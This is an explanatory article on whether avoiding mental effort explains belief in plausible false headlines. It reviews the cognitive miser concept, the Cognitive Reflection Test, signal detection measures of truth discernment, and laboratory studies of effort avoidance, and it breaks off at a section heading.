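# The cognitive miser and misinformation: does avoiding mental effort explain belief in plausible falsehoods?

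## What the cognitive miser idea is, and how belief in false news is measured

A "cognitive miser" is a person who avoids mental effort and takes shortcuts wherever possible. Social psychologists adopted the term in the early 1980s to explain errors in how people judge one another, and in the late 2010s researchers also began using it to explain why people believe false news. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Lazy, not biased*, argued that people fall for false headlines mainly because they think too little about them, rather than because they reason toward conclusions that suit their political party.

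Suppose a woman looking at her phone in August sees the false headline "Senate votes to end overtime pay for nurses", believes it and scrolls on. If she knows that the Senate is usually in recess in August, a few seconds of thought might have reminded her of that and led her to reject the headline. A reader who knows nothing of the Senate's calendar could think about it for an hour and still not know it was false. A reader who detests the party in control of the Senate might spend that hour finding more reasons to believe it. All three hold the same false belief, but only the one who knew about the recess and didn't think of it was a cognitive miser in the sense that matters.

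### From naive scientist to motivated tactician

According to the textbook chapter *Social thinking*, the leading social psychology theories of the 1970s had treated the ordinary person as a "naive scientist" who works out why other people behave as they do by rationally analysing cause and effect. By the end of that decade, too much evidence contradicted this view. People were poor scientists because their mental capacity was limited, because self-interest got in the way, or both.

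According to Miller and Laurin (2025), in *History of Social Psychology*, an older generation of psychologists explained errors by people's needs, such as the need to protect their self-esteem or to go on thinking that the world is just. Once the computer became the usual metaphor for the mind, researchers set out to show that ordinary information processing could produce the same errors without such needs. For example, people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which is called the false consensus effect. Thinking they are in the majority may comfort them. But people also mix mostly with others like themselves, so an estimate based on their acquaintances would be too high even without that motive. In 1982 Philip Tetlock and Ariel Levi concluded that experiments could not settle which explanation was right, because any attempt to arouse a need also changes what people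 have in mind. Forty years later, the dispute over false news is much the same.

Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor published their textbook *Social Cognition* in 1984, in the middle of this argument, and took the cognitive side. Looking back on it, Fiske and Taylor (2020), in *Social Cognition evolves*, explain that the plan was to push purely cognitive explanations to their limits and see how much they could account for without motives. Hence the miser, whom they describe as "saving scarce on-line processing capacity by taking shortcuts", stereotypes among them. (*Social thinking* credits the phrase itself to Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, whose book on human inference came out in 1980.)

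The experiments behind this idea studied how people perceive and remember other people, not news. In one, observers watched the same two people talking from different seats, and each tended to think that the speaker they faced had influenced the conversation more. In another, observers could remember that a woman had made a certain remark but not which woman. Fiske's dissertation, published in 1980, is the most relevant to later work. Participants saw photographs of 16 people who ranged from friendly to unfriendly and from civic-minded to irresponsible, and Fiske measured how long they looked at each. They spent little time on the mildly pleasant people and more on the unpleasant and the extreme ones. So even in this early research, people spent effort where there seemed to be something to learn. An ordinary-sounding headline, like a mildly pleasant face, gives people little reason to look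 closely.

Fiske and Taylor came to find their cognitive miser "a bit bloodless", and in the 1991 edition of their book they replaced it with the *motivated tactician*, a person who has several ways of thinking available and chooses among them according to goals, motives and needs. The choice may serve accuracy, or it may be defensive and serve speed or self-esteem. For example, a customer notices only a cashier's sex and age, because that is enough for buying groceries, but starts to pay attention to the individual if the cashier turns out to be a friend of a friend. Fiske similarly argued that bosses stereotype their subordinates partly because they control the resources and so have less need to know exactly who they are dealing with.

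The woman with the phone is careless with headlines in general if she is a miser, whereas a tactician's care depends on why she is reading. As a tactician, she doesn't check the headline while waiting for a bus, but a nurse deciding whether to join a protest might look it up.

Fiske and Taylor describe two further phases after the tactician. In the early 2000s, researchers treated people as "activated actors" and studied how thoughts about others affect emotion, brain activity and behaviour. More recently, they have emphasized "inequality enablers", people whose shortcuts help to maintain social hierarchies. Neither phase altered the account of effort, which has stayed roughly the same since 1991.

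### Unable or unwilling

Fiske and Taylor's phrase about saving scarce capacity combines the claim that the mind can handle only so much at once ("scarce") with the claim that people hold back from using the capacity they have ("saving"). Writers on the cognitive miser often move from one claim to the other without saying so, and the difference matters a lot for the question of false news.

Moskowitz (2005), in *Dual-Process Models*, allows that people fall back on easy judgments either because their capacity is limited or because they prefer to "think less". Doing other tasks at the same time, working to a deadline, or facing a hard task can all use up capacity. A person with limited capacity should judge better when given quiet and more time. A person who is avoiding effort may already have plenty of both, and will judge better only when given a reason to make the effort. *Effort avoidance*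 means not doing mental work one could do, because it feels burdensome. The word "miser" fits only this case, because a miser has resources but is unwilling to use them.

Neither remedy helps with a *knowledge limit*, which is a lack of the facts needed to see that a claim is false, however hard one thinks. For example, a reader may fail to spot a false claim because they have never heard of the August recess, not because they are overloaded or lazy.

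Moskowitz adds that effort does not guarantee fairness, because people can work hard to keep a bias, and rationalisations often take a lot of thought. So a reader who detests the party in power may believe the false headline more firmly after thinking about it, even with the capacity, the facts and the will to think.

### Shortcuts, reflection, and the bat and the ball

The cognitive miser's shortcuts are called *heuristics*. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) complained that researchers had come to use the word for nearly any decision process, and returned to Herbert Simon's definition of heuristics as "methods for arriving at satisfactory solutions with modest amounts of computation". A narrower sense is more useful in research on belief: a heuristic answers a hard question from an easy cue. For example, readers may find it hard to tell whether the Senate held a certain vote, but easy to tell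 whether the headline sounds familiar or describes the kind of thing the Senate would do. They can then use the easy answer in place of the hard one. People keep doing this because it often gives the right result.

The idea of a shortcut rests on a distinction between *intuitive* thinking, which is fast and takes little effort, and *deliberate* thinking, which is slower and takes more. Psychologists also call these System 1 and System 2, labels that Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, illustrates the first with recognising the face of one's mathematics teacher, which happens at once and without effort. He illustrates the second with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places. The answer, 138.43, doesn't spring to mind, and finding it takes a method and the patience to carry it out. Dual-process models,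 the theories built on this distinction, differ over how the two kinds of thinking interact. According to Miller and Laurin, proponents of these models have generally concluded that neither kind guarantees a good outcome.

Frederick was interested in problems where an answer springs to mind and is wrong. In the best known, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is what the ball costs. Most people think first of 10 cents. Daniel Kahneman and Frederick, quoted in drossbucket's *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), attribute this to the way $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00 and the pair costs 2x + 1.00. Setting this equal to 1.10 gives x = 0.05, so the ball costs 5 cents.

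Two more puzzles of the same type complete the *Cognitive Reflection Test*, or CRT. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? (Five minutes; the tempting answer is 100.) If a patch of lily pads doubles in size daily and covers a lake on day 48, when did it cover half? (Day 47; the tempting answer is 24.)

Frederick had several reasons for thinking that the wrong answers come to mind first. They were by far the most common errors. People who got the bat and ball problem right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out in favour of 5, and never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 guessed 62 percent, as one would expect if the people in error had noticed no difficulty. Respondents also did far better on a similar problem, in which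 a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The arithmetic there is no easier, but no wrong answer comes readily to mind.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students, over 26 months starting in January 2003. They solved an average of 1.24 of the three problems. A third solved none, and 17 percent solved all three. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had the highest scores, only 48 percent solved all three.

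Researchers on false news adopted the CRT as a measure of how inclined a person is to think past a first response. Frederick, who invented the test, wrote more broadly of "the ability or disposition to reflect on a question", so a low scorer may be unable to do better or may not care to. Psychologists still dispute how much of the score depends on reflection and how much on skill with numbers.

Whatever the test measures, the puzzle also differs from the headline in the information it gives the reader. The question about the ball contains everything needed to catch the error, and anyone who checks 10 cents against the stated total will see that it is wrong. To see that the headline about the nurses is false, the reader has to remember a contradicting fact or look one up.

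### Measuring belief in false news

Pennycook and Rand describe fake news as "blatantly inaccurate news headlines". A moment's reflection should expose a blatantly false headline, so a reader who believes one has probably not reflected. A *plausible falsehood*, by contrast, is a false claim that readers rate as likely to be true before checking it. Because this definition depends on readers' ratings rather than the claim itself, the same headline may be plausible to one public and absurd to another. The nurses headline would count if most people who saw it said, without checking, that it was probably true.

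In a typical study, participants see a mixture of true and false headlines and say which they believe. The simplest summary of their answers is *discernment*, which is how much more a person believes the true headlines than the false ones. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), 274 American Democrats and Republicans judged 80 political headlines, half of them true. On average, they called 46 percent of the true headlines and 28 percent of the false ones true, so discernment, measured as the difference, was 18 percentage points.

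That figure mixes two things, a person's ability to tell true from false and a person's general readiness to say "true". To pull them apart, researchers borrow *signal detection theory*, which, as *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* notes, psychologists first developed for the study of the senses. A true headline that the reader believes is a *hit*, and a false one that the reader believes is a *false alarm*. A reader who disbelieves a true headline has a *miss*, and one who disbelieves a false headline makes a *correct rejection*. From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA come two scores:

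d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1): it is the point below which that proportion of the curve lies. So z(0.5) is 0, and any proportion under a half has a negative z. With Hubeny and colleagues' rates, z(0.46) is about −0.10 and z(0.28) about −0.58, which gives

d′ = −0.10 − (−0.58) = 0.48

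c = −0.5 × [−0.10 + (−0.58)] = 0.34

The score d′, or *truth sensitivity*, measures how well a person tells true items from false ones. One can picture each headline as feeling more or less true to the reader. These feelings form one bell curve for false headlines and another of the same width, centered slightly higher, for true headlines. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. At zero the reader is guessing, and at 0.48 the curves still overlap heavily.

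The score c is the *acceptance threshold*, which is how true an item must feel before a person calls it true, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the reader is strict, and a negative c means the reader accepts items easily. Hubeny and colleagues' participants had a c of 0.34, which puts them on the strict side rather than the gullible one, and they rejected more than half of the true headlines.

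Hubeny and colleagues report a mean d′ of 0.52 and a mean c of 0.38. They calculated both scores for each participant and then averaged them, which gives slightly different results from using the average rates because z is not linear. Because z has no finite value at 0 or 1, they used a rate of 1/40 for participants who believed none of the 20 headlines in a category and 39/40 for those who believed all 20.

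d′ is worth computing because the simple difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate also depends on how suspicious a person is. Suppose the average participant became much more suspicious, with c rising from 0.34 to 1.5, but stayed equally good at telling true from false, with d′ still at 0.48. The hit rate would drop to about 10 percent and the false-alarm rate to about 4 percent, so the difference would shrink from 18 points to 6.

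The larger benefit appears when people believe the same number of false headlines. For example, three hypothetical readers might each judge 40 true and 40 false headlines and believe 11 of the false ones.

| Reader | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Ben | 32 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 1.44 | −0.12 |
| Cora, all headlines | 18 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
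| Cora, headlines that suit her party | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Cora, headlines that suit the other party | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.51 | 0.78 |

Ann is hard to convince, but she still believes false headlines because she can barely tell true from false. Ben tells them apart well but believes what he reads more readily. If he became as strict as Ann, he would believe only about 6 of the false headlines and still accept 26 of the true ones. Ann could also get down to 6 by becoming even stricter, but she would then believe only about 11 of the 40 true headlines. Someone who counted only her false beliefs would mistake this for an improvement.

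Cora's totals are the same as Ann's, and they differ only when the headlines are sorted by party. Cora tells true from false equally well on both sides, but she accepts claims that suit her own side much more readily. This lower acceptance threshold is *partisan bias*, which Hubeny and colleagues call myside bias and compute as the difference between the two values of c. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* uses the terms *truth discernment ability* and *overall belief*, which correspond closely to truth sensitivity and the acceptance threshold.

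If people believe false news because they spare themselves effort, thinking more should raise d′. This account is meant to explain errors like Ann's, and less obviously applies to Ben's and Cora's. But we can't conclude from a low d′ that Ann is a miser, because someone who knows about the August recess but fails to think of it will score low, and so will someone who has never heard of it. To tell these two cases apart, researchers have to change how much people think, or how much they know, and see whether d′ changes.

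## Theory: how sparing effort could lead to a false belief

Anyone who blames false beliefs on too little thinking assumes that readers judge a headline in steps. A reader first forms an impression of the headline, and something about it may or may not strike her as wrong. If something does, she may think further or let it go. If she thinks further, she may or may not know enough to correct her impression. A false belief can survive any of these steps, but only sometimes because she was avoiding effort.

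### First impressions and second thoughts

Psychologists worked out these steps on reasoning puzzles before applying them to news. In *What makes us think*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler (2015) proposed that people start deliberating when two intuitions clash. Many earlier theorists had held that deliberate thinking monitors intuitive thinking and corrects its errors. But this monitoring is already deliberate thinking, so on their view deliberation would cause itself.

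In one of their puzzles, a study tested 1,000 people, 995 of them nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, whom the researchers picked at random from the 1,000, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb, speaks well and puts a lot of time into his career. When asked whether Paul is more likely to be a nurse or a doctor, most people say doctor. But the two would be equally likely only if the description fit doctors 199 times as often as it fit nurses.

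In the model that Pennycook and colleagues built, a person goes through up to three stages:

1. Intuitive answers come to mind without effort, some faster than others. Here "doctor" comes first, from the stereotype, and "nurse" follows more weakly, from the numbers.
2. The person either registers that the answers conflict or doesn't. If not, the fastest answer goes through with hardly any thought.
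3. If the person does register the conflict, deliberate thinking begins, and it can go in two directions. In *rationalisation*, the person looks for reasons to keep the first answer and never seriously considers the other. In *decoupling*, the person holds back the first answer and replaces it, either with a rival intuition or with a new answer.

The woman who sees the headline "Senate votes to end overtime pay for nurses" in August first thinks that this is the kind of thing the Senate would do. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert went further and argued that understanding any statement begins with believing it. If she knows about the August recess, she may then think, less strongly, that this is an odd time for a vote. If she notices the conflict, she might tell herself that the Senate must have come back for an emergency session, which would be rationalisation. Or she might suspend her first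 impression and decide that there was probably no vote.

Paul's puzzle and the bat-and-ball problem both include the information needed to create a conflict in a reader's mind. With a headline, the reader has to supply that information from memory, so a falsehood that fits everything she happens to remember will create no conflict.

Many people who get puzzles like Paul's wrong seem to sense a problem when the conflicting information is in front of them. In experiments by Wim De Neys and others, people who wrongly chose the stereotype took longer over these puzzles than over versions in which the numbers and the description agreed. Brain scans also showed more activity in a region that responds to conflict. Franssens and De Neys, in *The effortless nature of conflict detection during thinking*, suggest that people can sense a conflict and still answer wrongly because noticing it takes much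 less effort than resolving it.

Pennycook and colleagues thought that detection fails more often than this work implied. They cut the puzzles down to a single trait, such as "kind", and two groups, such as nannies and politicians. In the first of four experiments, 62 students each answered 132 of these puzzles. If the students who nearly always followed the stereotype answered just as fast when the numbers contradicted it, they had presumably not noticed the contradiction. Pennycook and colleagues concluded from the four experiments that some errors come from failing to notice a conflict and others from noticing it but failing to correct the answer. They also cite an experiment with a different puzzle in which 44 percent of participants were no less confident in their wrong answers when there was a conflict than when there was none.

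For false news, the two kinds of failure call for different remedies. A prompt to stop and think might help a reader who noticed nothing wrong, but it would do less for one who had noticed a problem and explained it away. The word "miser" also fits the first reader less well. If noticing takes almost no effort, she saves almost none by failing to notice, and she never decides whether a second look is worth the trouble.

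### The knowledge a correction needs

Keith Stanovich argues that knowledge matters too. *Преодолевая экономию когнитивной обработки* (Stanovich, 2020), the Russian translation of a 2016 chapter on overcoming miserly processing, lists three things a person needs to avoid giving a tempting wrong answer. She has to detect that the intuitive answer needs overriding, have the *mindware* (rules, facts and procedures) to work out a better one, and have enough mental capacity to suppress the intuitive answer while she does so.

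Stanovich's main point is that these depend on one another. Without mindware there is nothing for the intuitive answer to conflict with, so there is nothing to detect. The better a person has learned the relevant rule, the more easily it comes to mind, and the easier both detection and override become. With enough practice the rule becomes an intuition itself and the right answer arrives first. Stanovich writes mostly about rules of probability and logic, but for a headline a plain fact can play the same part. Five readers of the headline about the nurses might differ like this:

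| What she knows about the August recess | What happens when she reads the headline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She has never heard of it | No rival idea comes up | Believes it, for lack of knowledge |
| She learned about it at school and hasn't thought of it since | She could recall it, but notices nothing odd | Believes it, because detection failed |
| She remembers it vaguely | Something seems off, but the first impression wins | Believes it, because override failed |
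| She knows it well | She stops, remembers the recess and doubts that there was a vote | Rejects it after some thought |
| She reports on Congress for a living | The headline looks wrong at once | Rejects it with no effort |

Stanovich classes only the errors in the second and third rows as miserly, and calls those in the first a mindware problem. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, make the same distinction between problems of processing and problems of content. Their example of miserly processing is the bat-and-ball problem, and their example of a content problem is a medical test. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. The test detects every infection, but 5 percent of healthy people also test positive. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is it that they have the virus? The most common answer is 95 percent. But among 1,000 people, the one who is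 infected and about 50 who are not will test positive, so the right answer is about 2 percent. Someone who has never learned to take the rarity of a disease into account could think about this for a long time and still answer 95 percent.

Stanovich and West also point out that some mindware, such as astrology, makes people reason worse. Suppose a reader wrongly believes that the Senate sits all through August. If she checks a false story against that belief and the two match, she will only be reassured.

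Stanovich describes a further kind of miserly error, in which a person does deliberate, but only about the version of the problem that is easiest to think about. The woman with the phone might think for several minutes about what losing overtime pay would do to nurses and never ask whether the vote happened.

The line between the two kinds of error is blurred, as Stanovich admits. A reader who half remembers the recess accepts the headline partly because her memory is weak and partly because she doesn't persist. It is also unclear whether knowledge works by making conflicts easier to notice. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, tested this with 196 adults. To measure how automatic their mindware was, Burič had them solve problems without a tempting wrong answer within 5 or 7 seconds while memorising a pattern of dots, which left little room for deliberation. They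 also solved puzzles like Paul's, and Burič measured how much they slowed down or lost confidence when they got the tricky ones wrong. People with more automatic mindware did somewhat better on the tricky puzzles, but on all measures except one they showed no more sign of noticing the conflict. Burič suggests that when the right answer comes to mind strongly enough, there may be no conflict left to notice, as with the reporter in the table.

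The reporter is also right without having thought hard. Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020), in *The smart intuitor*, raise the possibility that people with more cognitive capacity reason better largely because their first intuitions are better, rather than because they correct them more often. If so, a survey in which good reasoners spot more false headlines doesn't by itself show that they spent more effort on them.

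### What a second look costs

Suppose the woman does notice something odd. She might still not think it through, perhaps because thinking feels effortful and she doesn't expect it to be worthwhile. *The expected value of control* (Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen, 2013) expresses this idea as a formula. Control here means the mental processes a person needs to pursue a goal despite distraction or habit. The standard example is the Stroop task, in which people see the word GREEN printed in red and have to name the colour of the ink. People read the word automatically, so they need control to name the ink colour instead.

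They treat each possible use of control as a "signal" with two properties, what it is aimed at (naming the ink, say) and how strong it is. Its expected value is

EVC(signal, state) = Σᵢ Pr(outcomeᵢ | signal, state) × Value(outcomeᵢ) − Cost(signal)

The *state* is the current situation, including how hard the task is and how motivated the person is. To find a signal's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, given the signal and the state, adds up the products, and subtracts a penalty that rises with the signal's strength. The value of an outcome includes its later consequences, with distant ones counting for less. According to the theory, people choose the signal with the highest expected value. So they should try only as hard as is worthwhile, and try harder when the reward for success goes up.

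Shenhav and colleagues also treat conflict as a sign that a task needs more control, as when the word and the ink prompt different responses. Conflict plays the same part here as in the three-stage model, except that a person who registers it also weighs whether to act on it.

Shenhav and colleagues proposed the formula to describe what one brain region, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, computes. Neuroscientists still disagree about that. For example, *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* disputes one experiment's evidence that learning explains the region's activity better than control does. But the idea that people weigh effort against reward doesn't depend on where in the brain they do it.

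For a reader deciding whether to check a headline, the formula reduces to a simple rule. Let p be her suspicion that the claim is false, q the chance that thinking will expose it if it is false, V the value to her of catching it, and C the effort. Checking pays off only if the claim is false and she finds this out, which has probability p × q. So the expected value of checking is p × q × V − C. The expected value of scrolling on is zero, and she checks when

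p × q × V > C

The rule leaves out some things, such as the risk of talking herself out of a true claim. The numbers below are invented.

| Reader and headline | p | q | V | C | p × q × V | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual reader, implausible claim | 0.7 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 6.3 | Yes |
| Casual reader, plausible claim | 0.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Nurse deciding whether to join a protest, plausible claim | 0.1 | 0.5 | 30 | 1 | 1.5 | Yes |
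| Casual reader, plausible claim, a few seconds' thought only | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Yes, briefly |

The casual readers in the first two rows value the truth equally and find thinking equally tiresome, but only the one who sees the implausible claim checks it. Plausibility lowers p, since nothing about the headline arouses suspicion. It usually lowers q too, since a reader who can think of nothing against a claim at first is less likely to think of something later. V would have to exceed 20 to make checking the plausible claim worthwhile, compared with about 1.6 for the implausible one. The nurse's stakes are high enough to justify checking, as one would expect of Fiske and Taylor's motivated tactician. The last row allows for different amounts of effort. A few seconds' thought takes so little effort that it is worthwhile, although it will expose the falsehood only three times in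 ten.

Not checking can be the sensible choice. Suppose the casual reader is right to suspect that 10 of every 100 plausible headlines she sees are false. Checking all 100 would take 100 units of effort and expose 5 falsehoods, a benefit worth 50 units. She is therefore 50 units better off checking none, though she then believes all 10 falsehoods. Psychologists call this view *resource-rational analysis*. As Madhyastha (2026) summarises it in *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility*, people take shortcuts when further thinking would gain them little for the effort. Madhyastha's own model of a reader includes limits on memory and attention, but it was tested on collections of fact-checked claims and not on the judgments of people reading news, so it illustrates the idea more than it supports it.

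The calculation goes wrong if the reader's estimate of p is out of date. Suppose 40 of the 100 plausible headlines in her feed are now false, but she still puts p at 0.1. Checking them all would expose 20 falsehoods, worth 200, for the same 100 units of effort. She doesn't check, and this time she is worse off for it. Her mistake is in the estimate of p, and making her less averse to effort would fix it only indirectly.

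Stanovich similarly distinguishes benign environments from hostile ones. A benign environment offers cues that intuition can use, and nobody in it tries to exploit people who rely on them. Stanovich argues that the modern world is often hostile, and cites advertising as an example. False news is another, because its makers copy the look of real news, which makes readers less suspicious.

### Would more effort have helped?

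A reader who believes a plausible falsehood without thinking about it may not be a cognitive miser. If she knows nothing that contradicts the claim, q is zero in the formula, and thinking would not have been worth even a little effort. Effort avoidance explains a false belief only if more effort would have removed it. Otherwise, the cause is a lack of knowledge or something else.

In the table of five readers, the one who had never heard of the recess fails this test. The two who had heard of it and still believed the headline pass if further thought would have reminded them of the recess or made the doubt last. The woman who explained away the odd date with an emergency session is a harder case. More thinking of the same kind would not have changed her mind, so her problem is the direction of her effort rather than the amount.

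A person can meet the test without being at fault. A casual reader may sensibly choose not to scrutinize 100 plausible headlines. If she believes a false one that a minute's thought would have exposed, sparing effort explains her belief.

The theory also has to distinguish the effort of thinking, which can only bring up what the reader already knows, from the effort of searching the web, which can supply what she doesn't. A reader who has never heard of the recess might find out about it in thirty seconds with a search engine. If she didn't search, she was in one sense avoiding effort, but thinking harder would not have helped her. An experiment that gives people more time to think therefore tests a different claim from one that lets them look things up.

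Thinking harder must also raise people's d′, not just make false beliefs rarer, because false beliefs may become rarer only because people become stricter, as Ann could have done in the earlier example.

Researchers cannot observe what a reader would have believed if she had thought longer, so they compare groups. Unless they assign people at random to think more or less, the more reflective people may do better because they also know more. In their review *The Psychology of Fake News*, Pennycook and Rand (2021) link poor discernment to a lack of careful reasoning, a lack of relevant knowledge, and the use of heuristics such as familiarity.

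### Two predictions about thinking harder

The explanation so far mostly rests on the assumption that a reader who thinks harder, and knows enough, will end up closer to the truth. Psychologists disagree about this when the news is political. On what Pennycook and Rand's 2019 paper calls the *classical reasoning account*, deliberate thinking makes beliefs about news more accurate, whatever the reader's politics. On the rival account, *motivated System 2 reasoning*, which they trace to the legal scholar Dan Kahan, people use deliberate thinking to defend the beliefs of their political group, so better reasoners end up more polarised. The three-stage model allows for both, since deliberation about news would be mostly decoupling on the classical account and mostly rationalisation on the rival one.

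The two accounts lead to different expectations about people who reflect more:

| | Classical reasoning account | Motivated System 2 reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False headlines that suit the reader's party | Believe them less | Believe them more |
| False headlines that suit the other party | Believe them less | Believe them less |
| Truth sensitivity (d′) | Higher, for both parties' headlines | No higher overall |
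| Gap in acceptance threshold (c) between the two parties' headlines | No wider | Wider |

The top row is the most informative because the accounts make opposite predictions there. False headlines that suit the other party can't distinguish between the accounts, since a reader may reject such a headline because she recognizes that it is false or because she dislikes it. If most readers lack the relevant facts, reflection should make little difference in any row.

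Partisan bias can also arise without any deliberate defence of one's side. Pennycook and Rand cite research in which people argued hard against political arguments they disliked and passively accepted those they agreed with. The rule for checking headlines produces the same pattern if V depends on party. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader puts p at 0.2 and q at 0.8 for two false headlines. Exposing the one that smears her own party is worth 10 to her, and exposing the one that smears the other party is worth 4. With C at 1, she checks the first (1.6) and lets the second through (0.64). Her bias affects which headline she checks because she is sparing effort. Getting her to think equally hard about both would therefore shrink the gap in how readily she believes them, whereas it would widen the gap if she were using her reasoning to defend her party.

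## Laboratory tests of whether people avoid mental effort

The rule for checking headlines assumes that thinking has a cost, C. If C were zero, the woman with the phone would look into every headline she doubted even slightly. Psychologists assumed this cost existed long before anyone measured it. In 1954 Gordon Allport, explaining why people generalise too freely about groups, wrote that effort is disagreeable "except in the area of our most intense interests". Yet Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, found no earlier direct experimental test of the idea.

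News stories are poorly suited to testing whether people avoid mental effort, because readers also differ in what they know and which party they favour. Kool and colleagues therefore used tasks that anyone can do and that people have no opinions about.

### The easier deck

In one experiment, 43 people each drew 500 cards from two decks on a screen, choosing a deck every time. Each card had a number on it. If the number was blue, the participant said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In one deck the colour matched that of the previous card 90 percent of the time, so participants mostly kept answering the same question. In the other deck it matched only 10 percent of the time, so they had to keep switching between the questions, which takes concentration. The researchers didn't tell participants about this difference, only that they could move between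 the decks as they liked and could favour one if it came to seem preferable.

On average, participants chose the easier deck 68 percent of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. They expected to work for an hour whichever deck they chose, so they weren't trying to go home early. A wish to avoid mistakes doesn't explain the result either, because the 14 people who made more errors with the easier deck still chose it 80 percent of the time. Another 12 denied noticing that one deck switched more often, even after the experimenters described the difference. They chose the easier deck 71 percent of the time, so they were probably not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

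The woman with the phone could drift into skimming as those 12 people drifted towards the easier deck, without noticing that she was saving effort. She need not decide that a second look isn't worth the trouble.

The preference appeared again when sixteen people chose between subtractions that required carrying a digit and easier ones that didn't. They chose the easier subtractions 73 percent of the time, but only seven of them individually showed a reliable preference, and the other nine might have been choosing at random. Later studies found the same tendency, and its size depends on the tasks. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 people chose the option with less switching 65 percent of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, 50 people chose to follow a colour cue rather than judge numbers of items 87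 percent of the time.

Kool and colleagues also tested whether people avoid effort when doing so slows them down. Participants played a game on a partly filled grid of 88 squares, which they could win by either filling or clearing the whole grid. One key added pieces and another removed them, but the keys swapped roles depending on the colour of the pieces, which changed at random after each move. Players therefore had to keep a rule in mind, and switching from filling to clearing meant reversing it. In most games the number of pieces suddenly changed, so a player who had been filling the grid might find it nearly empty and quicker to clear.

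Players stuck with the slower plan in 43 percent of such cases. At the start of a game, when they had no rule to reverse, they chose it only 34 percent of the time. Kool and colleagues then paid a new group for each game they finished, and the gap almost vanished (32 percent against 30). One cent a game seemed to work as well as ten, although the groups were too small to rule out a difference. If one cent could overcome players' reluctance to reverse a rule, that reluctance was weak. Caring only slightly about whether a headline is true might then be enough to make a reader think about it for a few seconds.

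### Giving up money to think less

*What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) found that people would give up more money to avoid harder mental tasks. It adapted a method for measuring impatience, in which researchers find out how much money a person will give up to get the rest sooner. Here, people gave up money to do an easier version of the *N*-back task, in which letters appear one at a time and the participant has to recognise when a letter matches the one N places earlier. In the 1-back she only has to remember the previous letter, but in the 4-back she has to hold four letters in mind and update them each time a new one appears.

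After practising, each participant chose between $2 for redoing a harder level and a smaller sum, at first $1, for redoing the 1-back. The offer for the 1-back rose each time she chose the harder level and fell each time she chose the 1-back, and each change was half the size of the one before. For example, a participant who will do the 1-back for 98 cents or more accepts it at $1.00, then refuses it at $0.50, $0.75, $0.88, $0.94 and $0.97, and the offer ends at about $0.98. She is willing to give up $1.02 to avoid the harder level.

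That was the average for 25 adults aged 18 to 30 when the harder level was the 4-back. Another 25 adults, aged 63 to 88, gave up $1.60. The experimenters picked one of each person's choices at random, had them do that task again and paid them for it. Pay depended on keeping up the effort rather than on getting the answers right, so a participant who expected to do badly at the 4-back had no financial reason to avoid it. People still valued harder levels less after Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for speed and accuracy.

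People's willingness to exert mental effort depends on the kind of incentive as well as its size. *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* found people more willing to take on hard *N*-back levels to avoid losing money than to gain it. If this holds for news, a nurse should give more attention to a headline about a pay cut than to one about a raise.

### How thinking feels

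These experiments recorded people's choices but not their feelings. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies from 2019 and 2020 to find out whether thinking is unpleasant. The studies covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including students sorting sounds, fighter pilots in a simulator and surgeons operating on patients. All the studies used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate how hard they had to work and, separately, how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they felt.

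On a scale of 0 to 100, each extra point of effort was associated with 0.85 more points of these bad feelings. David and colleagues tested 15 things that might change this relationship, such as education, work experience, feedback and how much control people had over the task. Only the study's location made a significant difference, with a somewhat weaker relationship in studies from Asia than in those from Europe and North America. They concluded that mental effort is inherently unpleasant.

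However, the average rating for bad feelings was only about 35, so a typical task was not very unpleasant. The figure of 0.85 compares the average ratings of different tasks, so we can't tell from it whether a given person feels worse when she thinks harder. A task that people keep failing could leave them both overworked and discouraged.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort question measures how difficult a task is rather than how intensely people think. They add that the studies may not have included thinking that people choose to do. Theories of intrinsic motivation predict that such thinking feels better the more effort goes into it. News reading falls between assigned and chosen thinking, since nobody sets the woman with the phone a task, but she didn't pick up the phone in order to think.

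### People who choose the harder task

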